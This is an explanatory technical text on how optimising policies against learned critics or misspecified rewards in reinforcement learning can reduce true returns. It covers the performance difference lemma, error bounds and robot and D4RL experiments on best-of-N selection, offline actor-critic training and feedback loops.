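A policy acts many times, and changing its actions also changes which states it reaches. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the effect on the return, now called the performance difference lemma. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, states it for ordinary discounted returns. With J for a policy's true return and A for the advantage of an action under the old policy, it is

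J(new) − J(old) = E[ A(s₀,a₀) + γA(s₁,a₁) + γ²A(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here the new policy generates the states and actions. An equivalent form is 1/(1−γ) times the weighted average advantage, where a state at step t has weight (1−γ)γᵗ.

Suppose an agent follows the new policy for k steps and the old one from then on. Following the new policy for one more step changes the expected return by γᵏ times the average advantage of the action it takes at that step. Adding up these changes from k = 0 onwards gives the new policy's return minus the old policy's return.

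In the puck task with γ = 0.9, the old policy pushes 20 cm at a time and earns 0.729. A new policy pushes 40 cm at a time and reaches the mark on its second push, for a return of 0.9. Its first push has an advantage of 0.081. Its second push, made with 40 cm left, earns 1 where the old policy would earn 0.9, so its advantage is 0.1, or 0.09 after discounting. The first advantage and the discounted second add up to 0.171, the difference between the two policies' returns.

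Now suppose the new policy pushes 50 cm first, leaving 30 cm. The old policy would finish from there in two more pushes, so the first push again has an advantage of 0.081. But the old policy only visited distances of 80, 60, 40 and 20 cm, so if it collected all the data, the critic has to extrapolate at 30 cm. If the critic wrongly rates a 40 cm push highest there, the new policy takes it and the puck overshoots. That push has an advantage of −0.9, or −0.81 after discounting, which brings the total advantage to −0.729. The new policy gets a return of zero, even though its first push was a real improvement.

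An average over the recorded states would include the gain from the first push but not the loss from the second, because the data contain no attempt with 30 cm left. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". An actor trained offline typically maximises the critic's estimates averaged over the dataset's states, while the return depends on the states that the finished policy visits. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) proves that critic error can reduce the improvement in the dataset average by at most 2ε, if the predicted average is within ε of the true one for every policy along the way. This guarantee does not cover the return from running the policy, where a bad choice can lead to unfamiliar states and further bad choices.

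The mismatch can reverse an improvement even when all the advantages are exact. Kakade and Langford consider a policy that follows a proposed new policy with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. Let 𝔸 be the proposed policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let m be the largest average gain or loss from its choices in any single state. In units where returns are multiplied by 1−γ, the change in return is at least

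(α/(1−γ)) · [ 𝔸 − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1−α)) ]

For small α the first term dominates, so a positive average advantage guarantees improvement. As α grows, the policy spends more time in states where the average no longer applies. If 𝔸 is a fifth of m and γ is 0.99, the formula guarantees improvement only when the proposed policy makes at most about one in 900 decisions. Larger changes may still help, but Kakade and Langford report that a two-state example attains the lower limit for every α, so the actual loss can be as large as the formula allows.

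### How much can a nearly correct critic cost?

There is a limit to the damage if the critic is accurate everywhere. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, considered a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. Write Q* for the Q-function of an optimal policy. If Q̂ is within ε of Q* for every state and action, then in every state

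J(optimal) − J(greedy) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

The performance difference lemma gives a short proof. Suppose the greedy policy takes action b where the optimal action is a*. Then

Q*(s,b) ≥ Q̂(s,b) − ε ≥ Q̂(s,a*) − ε ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 2ε

The middle inequality holds because b has the highest estimate. Each decision therefore loses at most 2ε, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1−γ).

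For γ = 0.99, the bound is 200ε. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100, so an error of 0.1 could lower the return by up to 20, and an error of 0.5 by up to the full 100. In a task like the puck's, where the return is at most 1, the bound becomes uninformative at an error of 0.005. For estimates of state values, where the policy is derived using the known rewards and transition probabilities as well, Singh and Yee's bound is 2γε/(1−γ), or 198ε. *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives the same formula and describes it as quite likely loose, so typical losses may be much smaller.

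A similar bound compares the greedy policy with the one it replaces. Kakade and Langford note that if a policy is greedy on state-value estimates within ε of the current policy's true values, its return can be lower than the current policy's by at most 2γε/(1−γ). Neither bound guarantees that the new policy will be better than the current one.

These bounds are difficult to use because ε is the largest error over all states and actions, including those far from the data. In the a − a² example, someone who checked only the recorded actions would find an error of at most 0.0075. Since there is only one decision, γ = 0 and the bound on the loss would be 0.015. The actual loss relative to the best action is 2.25. Over the whole range from 0 to 2, the largest error is 3, which gives a valid bound of 6.

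Singh and Yee acknowledge that nobody can calculate ε directly without knowing the optimal values. We can instead use δ, the largest amount by which the estimates violate the optimal Bellman equation, because ε is at most δ/(1−γ). The bound then becomes 2δ/(1−γ)², or 20,000δ for γ = 0.99. Because δ is the maximum over all states and actions, a small Bellman error on the recorded steps does not guarantee that δ is small.

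### A geometric explanation for wrong rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how the true return can rise and then fall even without randomness or curvature in the error. The paper describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. For any fixed reward function, the return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces.

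A simplified version has only two behaviours. Suppose a policy does x of one and y of the other, with x at most 1 and y at most 2. The true return is 2x − y, but the designers wrote down the reward 2x + y. From x = 0 and y = 0, the written reward increases most steeply when x rises twice as fast as y. This also increases the true return, which reaches 1.5 at x = 1 and y = 0.5. Since x is then at its limit, the policy can earn more of the written reward only by raising y, and each unit of y lowers the true return by 1. When y reaches 2, the true return is back to 0.

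In general, the path of steepest ascent turns whenever it meets a face of the polytope, and after a turn it may lead away from the true goal. A larger angle between the two reward functions makes this more likely. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return falls in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. They optimised policies for rewards at varying distances from the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell.

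These results concern wrong rewards. The experiments used value iteration, a planning method that computes values from a known model of the environment, so they did not test a critic learned from limited data. The geometric argument also does not carry over directly to a wrong critic, because an offline actor's objective weights the critic's estimates by how often each state appears in the dataset, regardless of which states the new policy would visit. That objective is generally not linear in the new policy's occupancy measure, so it has no fixed angle with the true return.

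## What do experiments find when optimisation against a critic is increased?

The robot whose success rate fell from 10.4% to 0.6% runs on MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model with 5.5 billion parameters. The model learned to produce movements from camera images and a written instruction by imitating demonstrations. Kim and colleagues tested it in simulation on LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. It attempted each task 50 times, spread over the standard scene and four altered versions of it.

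For each task, a critic was trained on recorded attempts and then frozen. The robot then used best-of-N to choose each ten-time-step movement. The table gives success rates in per cent and the predicted advantage of the chosen movement over the average proposal.

| Suite | No critic | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Predicted advantage at N = 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
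| Object | 83.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

The average success rate over the four suites fell from 75.0% without the critic to 4.3% with four candidates. It also fell in the standard scenes alone, from 97.2% to 8.2%, so the altered scenes do not explain the drop.

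A programming error could produce numbers like these, for instance by making the robot carry out the movement with the lowest estimate. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the ranking was not reversed, that the candidates were independent samples, and that the critic was the same one that had worked with other methods. They also looked for tasks that did better with more candidates and found none. Four candidates gave the best result on every task with any success, apart from one tie. Choosing among the candidates at random would be a useful further check, since it should reproduce the success rate of the policy without a critic.

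The critics had passed an ordinary test on LIBERO tasks. They gave higher values to successful attempts than to failed ones, and the values rose as a successful attempt progressed. But this test compares different states, so a critic could pass it by recognising that the robot is already holding the right object and still be unable to tell which of four movements from the same position is best.

### How can four candidates do so much damage?

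Best-of-4 cannot make any movement much more likely than it was under the base policy. If the policy proposes a movement with probability p, the chance that it appears among N candidates is 1 − (1−p)ᴺ, which is at most Np. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which is about language models, uses this limit to bound the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a simpler bound:

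KL(best-of-N ‖ base) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

If no two actions have the same estimate, the divergence can be derived from u, the fraction of the base policy's proposals that an action outranks. For a single proposal, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the proposal with the highest estimate out of N, the density of u is N·uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/N, this equals log N − (N−1)/N. With ties, the divergence can only be smaller.

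The bound is 0.64 nats for four candidates and 1.84 nats for sixteen. By comparison, the puck policy that always made a push its base policy made one time in ten had a divergence of 2.30 nats.

However, the robot chooses again every ten time steps, so it makes 20 choices in a 200-step episode. Their divergences add up to as much as 12.7 nats, and a particular sequence of 20 movements can become up to 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely.

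Occasional disastrous movements, such as knocking the object off the table, cannot fully explain why success falls when the critic has more candidates to choose from. Suppose that an attempt fails only if the robot makes a disastrous movement, and that the critic picks one whenever the candidates include one. With four candidates, there are four times as many chances of disaster, so a success rate of s becomes s⁴. In the standard scenes, this would give 0.972⁴, or 89%, but the actual rate was 8.2%.

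More likely, the damage builds up over several movements that would each do little harm alone. If a movement goes slightly too far to the left, the policy's next movement will usually correct it. But if the critic overrates movements to the left, it may give another of them a higher estimate than the correction, and the robot will move further left. After several such movements, the robot may be in a position that neither the demonstrations nor the critic's data cover. This is an inference from the success rates. Kim and colleagues themselves explain that, as N grows, the highest estimate increasingly belongs to an unusual movement whose value the critic overestimates.

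### Gentler use of the same critic

The critics that badly hurt best-of-N helped slightly when Kim and colleagues used them for guidance, which adds the critic's gradient while the policy is still generating each movement. Three guidance methods, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, raised the average success rate from 75.0% to between 76.0% and 76.2%. Guidance makes small corrections to the policy's intended movement, so it relies on the critic's gradient near ordinary movements, whereas best-of-N relies on the critic to compare complete movements that may be very different from each other.

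These gains are small and may come partly from tuning. Kim and colleagues picked the guidance strength that gave the highest success rate on the tasks they were reporting. When they instead picked it using nine tasks in a suite and tested on the tenth, their method averaged about 75.3% and Zhou and colleagues' method averaged about 75.8%.

Best-of-N did not collapse with the other two robot policies tested. It raised the average success rate of SmolVLA, a smaller model, from 67.9% to 68.4% on the original LIBERO tasks, and that of π0.5 from 44.0% to 45.6% on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks. These figures use the best of N = 4, 8 and 16 for each suite, and 16 was never better than the smaller values. π0.5 carried out 50 time steps before choosing again, so the critic's errors had fewer chances to affect its actions. But SmolVLA chose every ten steps, like MolmoAct2, so the number of choices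 does not explain why only MolmoAct2 collapsed. The cause remains unclear. The MolmoAct2 result is evidence that best-of-N can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

### Giving the critic more weight during training

Choi and colleagues varied optimisation pressure in TD3+BC, an offline method whose actor maximises the critic's estimate minus a penalty for distance from the recorded actions. They tried 18 weights on the estimate, from 0.05 to 40, on nine D4RL datasets. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for a million training updates per run.

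They also tested multi-step proximal policy improvement, which splits the weight among several actors. With four actors, each gets a quarter. The first stays near the recorded actions, the second stays near the first, and so on. Only the last actor controls the robot. The table gives mean D4RL scores and, in brackets, the share of dataset and weight combinations that scored below 20.

| Total weight on the critic | TD3+BC | Two actors | Three actors | Four actors |
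|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1.5 | 66.6 (0%) | 69.0 (1.9%) | 68.7 (1.9%) | 69.1 (1.9%) |
| 2.5 to 10 | 41.9 (27.8%) | 63.8 (8.3%) | 71.2 (5.6%) | 79.9 (0%) |
| 12 to 40 | 19.3 (66.7%) | 24.9 (58.3%) | 33.2 (50.0%) | 41.4 (37.5%) |

Choi and colleagues chose the boundaries between these ranges after seeing the results, ending the first at 1.5 because TD3+BC scored highest there. Different boundaries would change the averages but barely affect the overall decline. When TD3+BC failed, it usually failed almost completely. In the two upper ranges combined, 47% of the combinations scored below 10, and only 12% scored between 10 and 40.

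This decline does not isolate the harm from exploiting a given critic, because raising the weight also changes the critic. TD3+BC's actor supplies the next action in the critic's bootstrapped targets. A higher weight moves these actions further from the data, so the critic learns from less reliable estimates while the actor optimises harder against it.

### Why do several small steps do better than one large one?

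Splitting the weight can lead to a different action even if the critic never changes. Choi and colleagues prove this with an example that translates easily into actions. Suppose an action has two components, x and y, the reference action is (1, 1), and the critic's estimate is −½(x² + 2y²), which is highest at (0, 0). A single actor with weight h maximises

−½(x² + 2y²) − [ (x−1)² + (y−1)² ] / 2h

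and chooses x = 1/(1+h) and y = 1/(1+2h). Two actors in succession, each with weight 1, end at (1/4, 1/9). To bring x down to 1/4, a single actor needs h = 3, but then y is 1/7. No single weight reaches the same action, because the second actor's penalty pulls it back to (1/2, 1/3) instead of (1, 1).

Moving the reference point did not explain the improvement on D4RL. Choi and colleagues ran a version in which the second, third and fourth actors all stayed near the first, with the same weights and number of updates. At total weights of 4, 7 and 10, moving the reference point lowered the mean score by 0.73 points compared with this version, with a 95% interval from 10.6 points lower to 8.1 points higher. The effect ranged from a gain of 24.9 points on one Hopper dataset to a loss of 32.8 on one HalfCheetah dataset.

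The improvement more likely comes from the first actor. Only this actor supplies the actions for the critic's targets, and it is trained in the same way as TD3+BC's actor, with a quarter of the weight. In the middle range, it already scored 70.4, compared with 41.9 for TD3+BC at the full weight. The fourth actor added another 9.1 points, but the 95% interval was −5.4 to 23.6. At total weights from 12 to 20, the fourth actor added nothing on average.

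The same total weight can therefore have very different results depending on how the algorithm applies it, and much of the difference seems to come from which actor the critic learns from. The four-actor policies that scored well were not especially cautious, since the last actor's actions were typically about a third further from the recorded actions than the first actor's.

A well-chosen weight removes most of the advantage of using four actors. Choi and colleagues picked the best weight for each method on two of the simulated bodies and tested it on the third. The four-actor method averaged 78.4, compared with 74.8 for TD3+BC. It scored 17.1 points higher on Hopper but 8.9 points lower on HalfCheetah. Its main benefit is that it works with a wider range of weights.

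Some of their other experiments used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains its critic only on recorded actions, so the actor does not influence the critic's targets. When the actor combined the critic's gradient with a penalty for leaving the data, additional steps raised the mean score at moderate weights. At the largest weight, the gain disappeared regardless of the number of steps. Too much optimisation can therefore be harmful even when it does not affect the critic.

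### Higher predicted values with lower success

Zhou and colleagues trained a critic with IQL, kept it fixed, and compared different ways of following its gradient. They tested these methods on 20 simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark, in which a robot arm moves cubes, solves button puzzles or rearranges a scene. Each dataset contained 100 million steps.

Zhou and colleagues' rule takes the gradient at a guess of the finished action. A simpler rule takes the gradient at the unfinished action, and they call this the "OOD gradient", for out-of-distribution. A third rule calculates how a change in the unfinished action would affect the finished one, by differentiating through all the remaining steps.

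The OOD gradient reached the highest predicted values of all, higher even than best-of-N. Its actions were also the furthest from their nearest neighbours in the dataset. Success rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Tasks | OOD gradient | Gradient at the guessed action | Gradient through all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 50.3 | 70.1 | 60.7 |
| Four cubes | 3.9 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 33.9 | 47.6 | 18.3 |
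| Scene | 86.9 | 87.0 | 68.3 |
| Average | 43.8 | 52.9 | 38.9 |

The OOD gradient had the highest predicted values but did 9 points worse on average than Zhou and colleagues' rule. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because they tuned the guidance weight separately for each rule and each group of tasks. The worst of the three rules, differentiating through all the steps, had both lower predicted values and lower success than the OOD gradient. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a gradient that is very sensitive to small changes in the action. A low predicted value can therefore be a sign of poor optimisation.

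The three rules also push actions in different directions, so comparing them does not show what happens as the pressure from one rule increases. Zhou and colleagues measured success with their own rule over a range of guidance weights. In most environments, raising the weight greatly improved success up to a point, but very large weights could reduce it. They also retrained the critic on half or a quarter of the data without changing the base policy, which lowered success on some tasks. Retraining the base policy on less data without changing the critic made little difference.

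With these critics, best-of-N gave higher success with sixteen candidates than with four, and slightly higher success with sixteen than guidance alone did. With MolmoAct2, sixteen candidates gave lower success than four. The very large datasets may be one reason for the difference, but the two studies also used different robots, policies and critics, so we can't tell from this comparison.

### Falling curves can have other causes

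Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, had already found that more candidates can help on one dataset and hurt on another. Their algorithm, expected-max Q-learning, has no separate actor. It fits a model of the behaviour policy and applies best-of-N to that model's actions, both when acting and when computing the critic's target:

y = r + γ max Q̂(s′,a′ᵢ), over a′₁, …, a′_N drawn from the behaviour model

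With N = 1, the critic learns the value of the behaviour policy. As N grows, the algorithm approaches Q-learning restricted to actions that the behaviour policy might take. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that if a table stores the values and the updates are exact, increasing N never makes the policy worse. A decline in practice must therefore come from errors in the critic or the behaviour model, or from incomplete training.

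In tests on D4RL with seven values of N between 5 and 400, the return rose with N on some datasets, as the theorem predicts. It tended to fall on the medium-expert datasets, and on several others it went up and down without a clear pattern. Even five candidates were often enough for a large improvement. On HalfCheetah's random dataset, choosing the best of five uniformly random actions raised the return from 0 to about 2,000.

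The declines on the medium-expert datasets looked alike but had different causes. On HalfCheetah, a large N slowed learning, and the policies were still improving when training ended. On Hopper, increasing the batch size from 100 to 256 largely fixed the problem. Walker2d was the only environment where the return climbed and then collapsed during training, as one would expect from over-optimisation. Two other offline algorithms showed the same pattern there. A lower score at a higher N therefore does not by itself show that the policy is exploiting its critic.

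The results also depended on which model proposed the candidate actions. When Ghasemipour and colleagues switched to a variational autoencoder, a different kind of generative model, most results became much worse and no dataset showed steady improvement as N increased. Yet the two behaviour models earned almost identical returns when they acted without a critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder represented the recorded actions less accurately and so proposed more out-of-distribution actions. Such actions can be too rare to affect a model's average return but still be selected by best-of-N.

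### Experiments with known true values

In the robot experiments, nobody knows the true value of the movements the critic rejected, so the success rate cannot show how much value was lost at each choice. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) uses an artificial problem in which every action's exact value is known. The recorded actions lie inside a disk, and the candidate actions come from both inside and outside it.

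The experiment used the same data and training budget to compare a critic trained on the Bellman equation with several contrastive critics, which learn to match actions with the goals they lead to. For every contrastive critic, drawing more candidates raised the score of the selected action but lowered its true value. With the Bellman critic, the selected action remained almost as good as the best candidate. Selecting from more candidates is therefore not harmful in itself, even when some of them are out of distribution.

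*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) repeats the same search with a perfect scorer, which shows whether the search itself causes any harm. Its learned scorers are not critics, since they learn from comparisons between pairs instead of from returns, but the selection works in the same way. Each candidate was a noisy copy of the action that an imitation policy would have taken. The table gives the average return on two simulated tasks:

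| | Opening a drawer | Sliding a plate |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy action, no selection | 755 | 878 |
| Best-of-16, scorer trained on 500 comparisons | 530 | 375 |
| Best-of-16, perfect scorer | 898 | 1,111 |

Selection improved the return with the perfect scorer and reduced it with the learned one, so the learned scorer's errors caused the loss. At every N, selecting with a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons gave a higher return than taking a single noisy action.

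A scorer's accuracy on ordinary test data did not predict how well it would hold up under a harder search. On the drawer task, a scorer that used camera images ranked 87% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 88% for one that used the simulator's state. Under hard search, the average return was 504 with the state-based scorer. With the image-based scorer, it was 283, and the drawer opened in only one run out of ten.

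## What happens when the critic keeps learning from the policy that exploits it?

An actor optimised against a frozen critic can exploit the critic's errors but cannot add to them. In ordinary actor-critic training, the critic keeps learning from bootstrapped targets that depend on the current actor's choices. If the actor picks an action because the critic overrates it, the next round of training also raises the critic's estimates for the steps that lead to that action.

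Suppose that, with 40 cm left, the critic values a 60 cm push at 1.2. The push overshoots, so its true value is 0, but the actor adopts it. The data also contain a 40 cm push from the start that leads to this position, and that push's target becomes 1.08 after discounting. An 80 cm push from the start earns 1, the most any policy can get. Even if the critic values the 80 cm push correctly, the actor will now choose the 40 cm push and then overshoot. A recorded push that leads to the start gets a target of 0.97, so the error spreads backwards.

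Fujimoto and colleagues call this a feedback loop and show how the errors add up. Training never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so a residual error δ remains at each state and action:

Q̂(s,a) = r + γE[ Q̂(s′,a′) ] − δ(s,a)

Replacing Q̂(s′,a′) by its own version of this equation, and repeating this for every later step, gives

Q̂(s₀,a₀) = E[ (r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + … ]

The critic estimates the return minus the discounted sum of future residual errors δ, averaged over the states and actions that the current policy will visit. A negative δ has the same effect as an extra reward. If δ is −0.01 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the estimate is too high by 1. Because the average depends on the policy, an actor can raise its predicted value by choosing actions that lead to negative residuals.

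### A fixed policy and a learning policy

Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper to test whether instability in the value estimates depends on the policy changing. They trained critics for a fixed policy and for one that kept learning from the critic's estimates, trying three target-network update speeds with each. With τ = 1 the target networks are the current networks, and with τ = 0.1 or 0.01 they lag behind. For the fixed policy, the estimates fluctuated more at τ = 1 but converged similarly at all three speeds. For the learning policy, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge wildly.

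A critic with a single parameter w shows how a change of policy can make value estimates grow without limit. Actions are numbers between 0 and 3, the estimate is Q̂ = w·a in every state, and the data contain only action 1, which always earns a reward of 0.1. If the policy always takes action 1 and γ is 0.9, the target is 0.1 + 0.9w, and training settles at the correct value, w = 1. An actor that follows the critic's slope moves to action 3, which changes the target to 0.1 + 2.7w. For any positive w, this target is higher than w, the current estimate for action 1, so training keeps increasing w. A table with a separate value for each action would avoid this problem, because raising the value of action 1 would not change the value of action 3. Slow target networks delay the growth in this example but don't stop it.

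Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the actor should be updated only after the critic's error has shrunk. Their algorithm TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) updates the actor once for every two critic updates. Removing this delay lowered the average return from 3,305 to 2,407 on Hopper and from 4,185 to 3,754 on Ant, but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

Some algorithms also train the critic on imagined steps from a learned model of the environment, which adds another source of error to the loop. *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the actor drifts into regions where the model's predictions are unrealistic, which biases the critic's targets further.

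### Exploiting the same errors repeatedly

In offline training, the errors persist because the data never change. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, call the result "iterative error exploitation". They write the residual with the opposite sign, as ε = −δ, and assume for simplicity that it depends only on the dataset and is the same for every policy. The estimate for a policy p is then

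Q̂ᵖ(s,a) = Qᵖ(s,a) + E[ ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + … ]

Under this assumption, repeated policy improvement optimises the reward r + ε, so the learner behaves as if it had been given the wrong reward function, even if r is exactly right. The errors are likely to be largest far from the data, so each improvement step tends to move the policy further away, and the sum of errors can eventually outweigh the true value.

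Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish iterative error exploitation from distribution shift, the growing difference between what the policy does and what the data contain. Distribution shift leaves fewer relevant examples for evaluating the policy, so its estimated value is less reliable. That would happen even if every critic were trained from scratch on a fresh sample of the behaviour policy's actions. Iterative error exploitation happens because successive critics share the same data, and usually their starting weights too, so the errors a policy exploited in one critic recur in the next.

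To tell the two apart, they saved policies at intervals during offline training on HalfCheetah's medium dataset. For each policy, they trained a new critic on separate data from a copy of the behaviour policy. They then compared both critics' estimates with actual returns from 1,000 recorded states and actions. The new critics' squared errors tended to grow as the policy moved away from the behaviour policy, as expected under distribution shift, but these critics did not share the original critic's bias towards overestimation. Their errors had not influenced the policy. Double Q-learning uses a similar separation, with one table evaluating the action chosen by the other.

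### A gridworld with noisy walls

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also built a 15-by-15 gridworld. Every action in the top right corner earns 1, while actions on the left and bottom walls earn −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The data are 100 trajectories of 100 steps, collected by a behaviour policy that moves at random 80% of the time and optimally the rest. The learner knows how every action moves it, so it only has to estimate the rewards, which it does by averaging the data. It then alternates between computing Q̂ for its current policy and choosing a new policy proportional to the behaviour policy times exp(Q̂/0.1).

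With so many noisy squares, some rewards are bound to look much better than they are. If the data contain an action only once, its recorded reward is above zero 31% of the time. With 25 samples, its average recorded reward is above zero only 0.6% of the time.

Such an error does far more damage when a policy can exploit it repeatedly. Suppose an action leaves the agent on the same wall square and has an average recorded reward of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, repeating it forever appears to be worth 1, although its true value is −5. From the bottom left corner, the good square is 28 steps away, and discounting reduces its reward to 0.9²⁸ × 10 = 0.52, so the learner will prefer to stay at the wall.

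The recorded reward is 0.6 too high, and a critic for the behaviour policy adds little to that error because the behaviour policy would repeat the action only about one time in five. Counting only immediate repeats, the action's value is 0.6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.73 too high. For a policy that always repeats the action, the error is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate, the policy was best after a single improvement step, and further steps made it worse.

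They then changed the behaviour policy so that it moved down and left, towards the noisy walls, whenever it was not moving at random. With this change, many steps did much better than one. The extra visits to the walls made the reward estimates there more accurate. The behaviour policy also reached the good square less often, so its Q-function carried little information about that square to the rest of the grid. Spreading that information took several rounds of evaluation and improvement.

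### One improvement step or many?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues made the same comparison on D4RL. Their one-step method trains a critic for the behaviour policy, trains a new policy against that critic with a KL penalty, and stops. The multi-step method does this five times, training a critic for each new policy, whereas the successive actors of Choi and colleagues share one critic. The iterative method is ordinary actor-critic training, which alternates between small updates to the actor and the critic. All three start from the same behaviour model and critic and train the policy for 100,000 gradient steps. The table gives mean scores over ten seeds, with the penalty tuned separately for each method.

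| Dataset | One step | Five steps | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
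| Hopper random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One step of policy improvement was clearly best on the medium datasets. With iterative training, performance often improved at first and then collapsed, unless a strong penalty kept the policy so close to the behaviour policy that all three methods did about equally well. The comparison used a plain critic, without the ensembles or conservative objectives that many iterative algorithms rely on, so it shows how iterative training behaves with few safeguards. Better iterative methods may degrade less.

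More steps helped on the random datasets for HalfCheetah and Hopper. Random data covers more of the possible actions, which makes the critic's errors smaller, and there is little to gain from staying near a policy that can barely move. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by mixing HalfCheetah's random and medium data in different proportions. One step outperformed iterative training with surprisingly little medium data in the mix. They have no theory that predicts the proportion at which this happens.

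In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) independently found that evaluating only the behaviour policy could match or beat iterative methods on some D4RL tasks. Their algorithm also lowers the values of unfamiliar actions and takes the lowest estimate from several critics, so avoiding iteration does not fully explain its success.

### What does fresh experience repair?

An online learner can try the actions its critic overrates. In the puck task, this breaks the loop quickly because overshooting ends the attempt. The new target is then 0 and contains no estimate that could be wrong.

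In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) tested how much a critic's accuracy depends on the agent trying the actions that the critic overestimates. They trained two DDPG agents side by side on Hopper for a million steps. One agent collected all the data, adding a little noise to its actions. The other never acted in the environment during training, but learned from the same replay buffer with the same algorithm. This second agent did far worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while those of the agent that collected the data stayed stable.

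The second agent received new data as the buffer grew, but that data came from the first agent acting on its own overestimates. The two agents started with different policies and their critics made different errors, so the actions the second agent preferred could go untested. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same instability when an agent trained on a complete, deliberately varied buffer of a million steps. Expert data did not help either, because the agent soon moved from the expert's actions to ones that its critic overrated.

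Even an agent that collects its own data may correct its critic slowly. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the process by which acting on an error produces the data that fix it. This process is reliable when each action has an immediate reward and no later consequences, because the agent picks an overrated action, observes its reward, and lowers the estimate. With bootstrapping, the observation may only reveal which state comes next. If the critic's estimate for that state is wrong, repeating the action will keep training the critic towards the wrong value.

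One example is a small tree with a root, two branches and four leaves. Each attempt starts at the root and ends with a reward at a leaf. A random policy visits the root on every attempt but each leaf on only a quarter of them. The value estimates near the root therefore get the most training, but their targets depend on the leaf values, which get the least. If the values were stored in a table, the leaf values would still become correct eventually. But a neural network shares parameters between states, so an update at the root can also spoil a leaf value that was already correct. Training the leaves first and working back towards the root corrects the values in a few passes.

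Kumar and colleagues proved that the delay can grow exponentially with the depth H of the problem. In a family of problems with 2ᴴ states, learning from the agent's own data takes a number of exact updates that grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ, if it converges at all, even when the critic can represent the optimal values almost perfectly and every transition is available. This lower bound grows much more slowly than the number of states. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, there are about a million states, but γ⁻ᴴ is only about 8.

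They also measured the effect in small problems whose optimal values they could calculate, again supplying every transition to rule out missing data as the cause. The critic's errors in the states the policy visited most shrank when the targets were true values, but errors in frequently visited states grew for long periods when the targets were bootstrapped. With bootstrapped targets, the total error sometimes jumped and the return dropped, even after the policy had become nearly optimal. DisCor, their remedy, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. On MT10, a set of robot tasks that one policy must learn together, and on several other manipulation tasks, it reached a final success rate 50% higher than soft actor-critic's.

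### Many updates for each new observation

Between environment steps, an online learner, like an offline one, has no new data to correct its critic's errors. The update-to-data ratio, also called the replay ratio, is the number of gradient updates per environment step. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy algorithms keep it at 1 or below, whereas recent ones use ratios of around 20 to learn more from each observation. A high ratio gives the actor more updates in which to exploit the critic's errors before new data can correct them.

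Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can rely too much on early experience and ignore useful evidence that comes later. They attributed this to overfitting, and consistently improved performance by periodically resetting part of the agent while keeping its data.

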